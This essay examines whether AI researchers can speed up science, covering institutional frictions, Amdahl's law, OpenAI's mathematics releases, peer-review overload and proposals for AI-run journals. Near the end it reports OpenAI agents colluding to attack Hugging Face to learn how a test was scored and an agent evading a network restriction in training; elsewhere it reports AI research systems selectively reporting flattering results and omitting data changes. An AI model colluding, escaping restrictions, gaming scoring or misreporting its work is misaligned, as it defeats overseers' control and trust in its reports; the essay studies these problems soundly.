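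Nobody has measured compounding directly. Proposals that scientists never wrote leave no record, and neither do the discoveries that would have followed. Twenty years or more can pass between an obscure finding and its main use, while funding, technology and the people in the field all change. Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem, because a field that one country neglects may open up in another, and scientists in both will then read the same papers.

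## Which frictions AI researchers could avoid

Replacing human researchers with AI would remove only some of the institutional friction in science, however much that friction has contributed to the slowdown. An AI system has no career to protect, but a hospital would still need an ethics board's approval before testing the system's new drug on patients.

### Careers, laws and nature

Some frictions exist because human researchers train for years, wait for jobs, worry about tenure and grow old. Others come from legal and funding requirements, which are the same whoever does the research. Some delays, such as the time cells take to grow, aren't institutional.

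Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives examples of all three from biomedicine. Training a scientist to work independently takes years. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and universities' lawyers can spend months negotiating a data-sharing agreement. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some mouse models of disease give no useful results until the animals have aged.

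| Source of delay or loss | Where it comes from | Could AI researchers avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Years of training | Human lives | Mostly, because a developer can copy a trained system |
| Waiting for a post, tenure, late retirement | Human careers | Yes, though their human supervisors still have careers |
| Meetings and handovers in a team | Partly human limits | Partly, if one system can do several specialists' work |
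| Competition for grants | Funders | Only if their owner pays for the research |
| Ethics, animal and biosafety approval | Laws | No |
| Contracts and data agreements | Laws and institutions | No, though AI can draft the documents |
| Growth of cells, course of a disease | Nature | No |
| Burden of knowledge | The stock of past discoveries | Mostly, for knowledge that someone has written down |

Every copy of a trained model starts with what the model has already learned, so AI could avoid much of the burden of knowledge, though this burden is not an institutional friction. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AI agents (systems that plan and carry out a task with little supervision) making connections across disciplines that no single researcher would have time to trace.

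This advantage is weaker for knowledge that isn't in the literature. Google DeepMind acknowledges that AI models lack practical skills, such as getting a difficult cell line to grow, although scientists can now write some of this knowledge down as instructions for an agent. Models also can't learn from failed experiments that nobody published.

Avoiding the burden of knowledge may help more than avoiding academic politics. In the estimates given earlier, late starts, whatever their cause, account for a much larger share of the decline than entrenched leaders do.

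AI companies avoid grant panels because they have their own money, and the human scientists they employ avoid them for the same reason. A university laboratory that uses the same AI system as a company still has to find the money to run it. Google DeepMind expects laboratories to spend more in total on agents as the agents take on longer tasks, even though the cost of a given capability is falling fast.

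### How much faster a project can get

Amdahl's law, a rule from engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of a project's time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The rest of the project takes as long as before, so the whole project can't become more than 1 ÷ (1 − p) times faster, however large s is.

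Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, two of which go into designing the drug. If AI does the design work ten times faster, the programme takes 8.2 years. Even if the design work were instant, the programme would take 8 years, which is only 1.25 times faster. Suppose a mathematics project takes two years, and reasoning accounts for 95% of that time. The table gives the speed-up for both, and for a biomedical project in which AI helps only with reading and forming hypotheses. All the shares of time are illustrative.

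| Project | Share of time AI accelerates | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical study, reading and hypotheses only | 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Drug programme | 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Mathematics | 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The formula assumes that the remaining steps don't get longer. In the mathematics example, they take about five weeks, most of which other people spend checking the proof. If AI reasons 100 times faster but writes a proof that takes six months to check, the project is about 4 times faster instead of 17.

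As AI shortens some steps in research, fixing the remaining ones becomes more important. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman attributes most of the speed to reorganising the laboratory. The company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Advance approval is an institutional reform that laboratories without AI could also use.

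### More projects and better experiments

Amdahl's law gives the time one project takes, but not how many discoveries a field makes. A company with cheap AI designers could run more drug programmes at once and choose better candidates:

successes per year = programmes under way × chance of success ÷ years per programme

Teslo puts the success rate for drugs entering clinical trials at about 10%. With 100 ten-year programmes under way, that means one success a year, if we ignore programmes that end early. Suppose AI makes design instant, which shortens each programme to eight years, and doubles the success rate. The same 100 programmes would then produce 2.5 successes a year, and 200 programmes would produce 5. That is five times the original output, although each programme is only 1.25 times faster.

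AI might also need fewer rounds of experiments. If each round of laboratory tests takes six months and AI finds a good molecule in two rounds instead of four, it saves a year, even though each round takes just as long. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) make this case in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* for fields where experiments limit the pace of research. They argue that AI can help scientists design the next experiment by comparing earlier results with far more hypotheses than a person could.

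Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, build a similar idea into a model of research. They model a team's output as the product of its productivity at each stage: generating questions, ideas and designs, and testing them. Doubling productivity in design therefore doubles output even if testing is no faster, and poor performance at any one stage reduces the output of the whole process.

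More programmes need more laboratories, money and patients, and running them in parallel doesn't help when one experiment depends on the result of another. Better choices also depend on better data. Teslo notes that drug-development AI is trained mainly on data from cells and animals, which often differ from humans in how they respond to drugs. The missing data has to come from trials in people, so AI predictions can't improve faster than those trials run.

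A reader's comment on Blekhman's essay suggests a cheap way to test whether AI chooses better experiments. A laboratory would test two or three of the AI's lower-ranked candidates alongside its top-ranked ones and compare how often each group works. If the top-ranked candidates do no better over many tests, the ranking adds nothing.

### Evidence from Co-Scientist

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Before they published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI system for generating and ranking hypotheses. Within two days it produced five possible explanations. Its top-ranked explanation was the one his team had reached, that the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species.

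Google DeepMind says the insight would have saved the team years. That is plausible, but the team spent part of the decade proving the idea. If half the time went into experiments the team would have needed anyway, an early hint could at most have doubled its speed. Clues may also have appeared in earlier papers, even though the answer was unpublished.

In the other case, Co-Scientist proposed ideas before anyone knew the answer. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. He chose two and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his choices worked, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate.

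Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If exactly two of the five work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three choices 30% of the time by chance. The developer also selected both stories for publication, so they show that the system can produce ideas worth testing, but not how often it does. The drugs would still need trials in patients.

### OpenAI's mathematics release

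Mathematics is a better test of what AI can do without most of these frictions, because it needs no patients, cells or ethics boards. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported ten results on long-standing problems. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. The rise from 1 to 10 to 372 partly reflects how many problems the company chose to try and which results it chose to publish.

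According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of attempts led to a claimed result. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each success required about 32 hours of computing, which would still be very little for a problem that experts had failed to solve for years.

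OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, so it is hard to judge whether the model solves the problems mathematicians care about most or just those that suit it. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single instruction to a single AI agent. If so, the model needed no team and very little coordination. But OpenAI has not released the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the claim as unverified until others can use the model to repeat the results.

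#### Checking the proofs

OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At first it supplied them for only 127 of the 372 problems, about a third, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported translations for about 42% of the main results, perhaps because OpenAI had added more.

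Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The 17 affected papers are about 2% of the release, but that figure counts only the problems found early and doesn't measure the true error rate. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

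Even a successful computer check may not validate the written paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a computer-checkable proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

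#### Understanding the proofs

Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true, because the method may help with other problems. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was kinder about the papers he looked at and noted that their citations of other people's work had improved.

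After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter about how AI companies use open problems to test their models. They warned that this could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what the October papers achieved.

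Mathematics may have sped up enormously as measured by the number of problems solved, but the gain in ideas that other people can use is much smaller so far. That gain should grow as people, or other AI systems, rewrite the proofs more clearly. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences for this purpose.

### Developers' own figures

OpenAI and other AI companies can choose their own problems and run research on their own computers without applying to an outside funder. Their published figures are the closest thing to a measure of AI-led research without grant panels, but those below are all self-reported and measure different things.

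| Developer | Self-reported figure | Time or work it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October mathematics release | About three hours of computing per average result | Failed attempts, and checking by mathematicians |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes problem | 88 hours for a solution, 17 more to formalise and verify it | Weeks of work by mathematicians trying to follow the proof |
| FutureHouse, a non-profit AI laboratory | One day of its Kosmos system equals six months of research | Repeating the findings, and much of the laboratory work |
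| Capable | 24 hours from drug design to experimental data | Building the facility, and any trials in people |

The Kosmos figure relies on early users' guesses about how long the work would have taken them. A six-month project may also include meetings, interruptions and waiting, so some of the system's apparent speed probably comes from doing one thing at a time. An independent team could settle this by giving the same new questions to Kosmos and to human researchers, then counting how many findings from each prove correct.

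### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that once powerful AI exists, biology and medicine could make progress ten times faster, achieving in 5 to 10 years what would otherwise take 50 to 100. By Amdahl's law, a project can go ten times faster only if AI accelerates at least 90% of it, far more than the 20% in the drug example.

A whole field could also produce ten times as many successful drugs per year if companies ran twice as many programmes, each programme were 1.25 times faster, and the success rate quadrupled from 10% to 40%. But the first drugs would still take eight years to arrive, too late for a five-year forecast and near the end of a ten-year one. Amodei's forecast therefore also requires much shorter trials.

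In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials might take one year because AI would design better drugs. Teslo replied that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if designers are confident in a drug, hospitals still have to recruit patients and follow them until the treatment has had time to work.

She is mostly right, but a trial can be faster when the drug is much more effective. The osteoporosis trial described earlier needed about 510 fractures to detect the effect of a drug that prevents a quarter of fractures. By the same formula, a trial of a drug that prevents half would need only about 90, which about 6,000 people would have in one year. Teslo notes that researchers can also stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming. A one-year trial would still reveal little about side effects that take longer to appear, and perhaps few of the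 drugs AI designs will be that much better than existing ones.

Economists' doubts extend beyond medicine. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise GDP by at most 0.9% over ten years. But he left out any effect on the process of science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within the decade. Amodei predicts such advances, so Acemoglu's estimate is weak evidence against him.

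Charles Jones, a co-author of the original study of research productivity, takes faster discovery seriously but expects a slow start. In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, the tasks that improve most slowly hold back the rest of the economy. Agrawal and colleagues report that automation in this model raises output only 4% above its normal path after 20 years and 19% after 40. Jones also calculates that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50% even if the machines were infinitely productive, the same result as Amdahl's law with p equal to one third.

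These estimates are for the whole economy, and biology could advance much faster than GDP. The more direct economic objection is that experiments and trials limit scientific output. Agrawal and colleagues also expect human judgement to remain important for perhaps another decade, especially where data are scarce. They wrote before the October mathematics release, and that release is some evidence that AI can now do more of the reasoning than they expected. But computers can often check mathematical proofs, and they can't check a theory about ageing in the same way.

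AI leaders have a commercial reason to be optimistic, since bold forecasts help them raise money. The history of computers also suggests caution. Blekhman recalls that American firms invested heavily in computers for more than a decade before productivity rose in the late 1990s, and it rose only after firms had reorganised their work. AI may spread faster, but hospitals and regulators would still need to reorganise in similar ways.

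Even if Amodei were right about some fields, progress would probably be slower in fields that need long trials. Teslo's most extreme example is ageing, because proving that a treatment extends healthy life could mean following large numbers of people for decades.

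## How AI researchers could reproduce or worsen the frictions

Long trials would slow AI researchers, but these systems could also create delays, because someone still has to check the proposals and papers they produce. If AI makes writing easy while expert attention stays scarce, scientists could publish far more without making many more discoveries that others can trust.

### More proposals and papers

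In July 2025 NIH announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator and would not consider proposals that AI had substantially developed. Its notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, said that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Few investigators submit more than six a year, so the limit mainly stops extreme cases. It doesn't prevent a scientist from using AI to go from one application a year to three.

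Writing proposals faster with AI may not give scientists more time for research, because in the contest model of grant applications they would use the time saved to strengthen their proposals. AI also makes it easier to write up a poor idea convincingly. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, warns that AI-assisted proposals can have the vocabulary, structure and citations that panels look for without the intellectual depth to match. Panels would then have more to read and would learn less from each proposal.

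The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received 7,243 submissions for 2024 (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*). For 2026, it received 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*). Papers still got about 3.9 reviews each on average, so the conference needed 2.7 times as many reviews as two years earlier. AI research was booming anyway, so AI writing tools explain only part of the increase.

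More weak submissions can make a literature less reliable even if reviewers are as good as before. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of good papers and 10% of weak ones. If they receive 100 good and 300 weak submissions, they accept 80 good and 30 weak, so 27% of the published papers are weak. If the number of weak submissions triples, that share rises to 53%. Some of the new papers are careless. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites an audit of biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023.

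AI's effect on scientists' output is harder to estimate. Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, using software that detects AI-assisted abstracts. They treated a scientist's first flagged abstract as the start of AI use and compared adopters with similar scientists who had no flagged abstracts. After adoption, output rose by 36% in a repository for physics, mathematics and related subjects, 53% in one for biology and 60% in one for social science. The estimated gains were largest for scientists with Asian names, perhaps because AI helps most with writing in a second language.

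*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that this method finds a rise even when AI has no effect. The month before a scientist's first flagged paper contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to have fewer papers than usual. In a simplified case where the software flags 20% of papers at random, that month has 20% fewer papers than normal, and a return to normal then looks like a 25% rise. Replacing the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find" gave an effect of 0.37 on the study's scale, compared with 0.36 in the comment's replication of the original. AI may still have raised output, but the reported increase is poor evidence for it.

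The study also found that, among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. This finding doesn't depend on when scientists adopted AI. Editors have therefore lost a rough guide to quality. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations, which would help established leaders. The overall change may be small so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which looks for changes in scientific writing, concludes that the systemic impact on research "remains limited".

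### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Citation counts already draw researchers towards established topics, and AI could also strengthen that pull. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognise the use of AI from titles and abstracts identified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the results mainly concern older machine-learning methods.

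| Measure | With AI, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Expected time before a junior scientist leads a project | 7.3 years instead of 8.7 |
| Junior scientists per team | 2.0 instead of 2.9 |
| Range of topics in a batch of papers | 4.6% narrower |
| How often papers that cite the same work also cite each other | 22% less |

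Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely batches of AI and non-AI papers were spread. AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data, and the scientists who followed up on them tended to work separately, sometimes on overlapping problems.

The personal gains may partly reflect who adopts AI. The differences persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but the team says it can't fully establish cause and effect. The narrower range of AI papers also doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed, because papers that share any method may resemble one another and fewer than 1% of papers used AI. The narrower range would matter much more if AI did most research.

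AI researchers could also share blind spots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a study of leading models from four companies, which found correlations above 0.8 between the models' errors in chemistry and physics. A thousand AI researchers might therefore explore far fewer independent ideas than a thousand people.

AI search tools seem to have had the opposite effect on reading. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who arrived through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to those who came through Google. They also opened slightly newer and less-cited papers. This part of their study avoids the problem with dating AI adoption. AI may broaden what scientists read while drawing their own research towards topics with plenty of data.

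### Learning to please reviewers

A developer can train a research system by rewarding it when an automated reviewer scores its papers highly, or can keep the versions whose papers get accepted. Either method selects for whatever raises scores or gets papers accepted, much as laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model copied the methods that produced the most publications. AI could make this selection much faster.

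Liu and colleagues model how authors and reviewers influence each other. Authors choose between safe papers, which they design to get accepted, and exploratory ones. Reviewers choose between careful checks and quick judgements based on appearances. In the model's main example, acceptance is worth 1 to the author, and each paper has a cost:

payoff = chance of acceptance − cost of the paper

| | If all reviews are careful | If all reviews are quick |
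|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance, safe paper | 45% | 65% |
| Chance of acceptance, exploratory paper | 65% | 45% |
| Payoff, safe paper (cost 0.1) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Payoff, exploratory paper (cost 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Payoff, two safe papers | 0.70 | 1.10 |

Once more than a quarter of reviews are quick, authors do better by writing safe papers. Once more than half of authors write safe papers, the extra workload gives reviewers more reason to write quick reviews. Because each change encourages the other, the community can get stuck with safe papers and quick reviews. It would still publish 65% of submissions, but if a safe paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39.

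AI researchers could shift research toward safe papers just by working faster, because two safe papers bring more reward than one exploratory paper, even when every review is careful. This result rests on invented inputs, however, and the same shift would benefit science if safe papers were worth more than exploratory ones.

There is some evidence that AI reviewers are too lenient. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers. Some of these reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave passing scores. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people rated as novel, but the AI model GPT-4o was not.

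AI research systems can also select misleading results without any outside reviewer. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on finding hidden rules in strings of coloured shapes. They invented the task so that neither system could have learned the answers in training.

Both systems favoured experiments that had done well on the test data when choosing which to report, which makes a method look better than it is. They also sometimes created their own datasets or used only part of the data, and left this out of the paper. Neither looked at the test data while training its methods, and there was no sign that either deliberately chose flattering measures of success. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers detected the faults with 51% accuracy, little better than guessing. With the systems'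 logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

### Tests of AI-written research

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers submitted three of its papers to blind review at an ICLR workshop in 2025. They reported in *Nature* in 2026 that one had scored well enough for acceptance. They had withdrawn it, as agreed in advance.

One acceptance in three submissions is weak evidence of reliable research. If each paper had only a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would be accepted 27% of the time. Workshops are also generally less selective than the main conference, and conference reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

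*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used expert reviewers instead. It gave the research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

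The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing broken computing environments. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, inconclusive tests. Automated reviewers identified many of the weaknesses the experts later found, but the agents mainly added caveats in response instead of changing their approach. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

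Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The results could soon be outdated, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Still, the experiment is a better guide to open-ended research than workshop acceptance, because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

### Verification and trust

Lovén argues that AI has made expert judgement easy to imitate. Journals, universities and funders exist to certify such judgement, so a flood of convincing reviews and papers makes these institutions' approval less informative. Verified results become scarce, as do trust in institutions, reliable records of how AI produced a result, and what he calls integration capacity. Integration capacity is the amount of machine judgement a scientific community will accept before it stops trusting the journals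 and panels that use it. Better software can't directly raise this limit, but the limit can rise if people see that someone has checked the machines' work.

This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the limit. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports a related finding, that readers rated manuscripts 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they knew AI had helped. This gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI, and only about 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose it.

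Using AI to review grant applications could clear a backlog and still damage trust. NIH and the National Science Foundation currently prohibit AI in peer review, according to *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026). The paper models scientists who protest against political interference by refusing to review or by flooding a funder with proposals. If 20% refuse and 20% flood, the shortfall in reviews equals half the funder's normal capacity. In the model, AI can fill this gap, but only public acceptance can restore trust. Every funder in the main simulations ended up with an unmanageable backlog, and whether trust recovered depended on chance. The inputs are not based on data, so the model can't predict how likely these outcomes are.

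AI may also reduce the number of experts who can check its work. Junior scientists do much of the routine work that AI takes over, and they learn by doing it. In two experiments on learning to program, students who had AI write their solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. Laboratories could therefore keep training people while using AI, but they would have to plan for it.

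### Whether AI could slow science

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also took part in the tests of Claude Opus 4.8, argue more generally in their 2025 essay *Could AI Slow Science?* that the number of papers isn't what limits progress, because it has grown so much faster than measured progress. On this view, using AI to write more papers wouldn't remove the limit, just as adding lanes to a road doesn't clear a traffic jam caused by a toll booth.

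AI would slow science if the extra papers made useful ones harder to find or spread errors. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that scientists could use AI to make accurate predictions from a bad theory and so keep using it, as ancient astronomers did when they added ever more circles to Earth-centred models. Part of their evidence comes from the disputed disruption index, but their argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on it.

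The best reply is that AI can also check, replicate and review research. *AI article reviews dominate human peer reviews at their best*, a 2026 working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, presents AI as the better reviewer. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' automated self-reviews never recommended acceptance. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the tests can't show whether the same reviewers would have recognised a good one.

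Much depends on whether AI reduces the work of checking papers as fast as it reduces the work of writing them. Lovén expects AI to give checkers a lasting advantage where they can compare a claim with a definite answer, for example by rerunning code or looking up a citation. It helps much less with judging whether a question is worth asking, because authors can use the same tools to make a paper sound important. AI could therefore speed up mathematics and computing while overloading fields where a check takes months in a laboratory.

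### Approval rules for AI research

AI research is also acquiring its own safety checks. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the test was scored (Törnberg, 2026, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*).

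The following month OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training, and the company announced a broader pause until it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses resemble those in research on dangerous pathogens, where work also stopped until someone decided how to do it safely. But the companies imposed them on themselves, so the pauses are not yet comparable to approval by an ethics board.

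As research gets faster, a fixed wait takes up a larger share of each project's time. A two-week approval adds about 4% to a one-year project, but it would more than triple the length of a six-day project like those given to the AI agents. Laboratories will have a strong incentive to approve whole classes of experiments in advance, or to skip approval.

### Institutions designed for AI researchers

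Törnberg proposes that anyone who runs AI researchers should earn the right to publish by reviewing other work. At ICLR's current rate, each submission would require about four reviews. The supply of reviews would then grow with the number of papers, but the rule could encourage superficial reviews or deals between authors. He would therefore have others check the reviews, and would assign reviewers that use different AI models. Using different models may help less than expected if they share most of their errors.

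He would also judge whether a result is sound separately from whether it is important. A journal for AI researchers could publish every sound result, including failures and replications, and use importance only to decide what to show readers first. This would reduce the incentive to hide null results.

Other proposals aim to make work easier to check. Luo and colleagues want journals to require the full logs and code of AI-run research. Lovén wants journals to state which claims someone has reproduced, and funders to pay for the checks so that checkers don't depend on the authors they assess. Liu and colleagues suggest paying for careful reviews or auditing papers at random. In their example, careful audits must cover more than 75% of submissions to guarantee that a community moves away from safe papers and quick reviews. Acting before those habits take hold would probably be much cheaper.

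Such rules should be easier to test on AI researchers than on people. Törnberg suggests giving identical groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, and planting known errors in manuscripts to see which group finds more. He runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that uses several of his rules, but has not yet published results that show whether the rules work.
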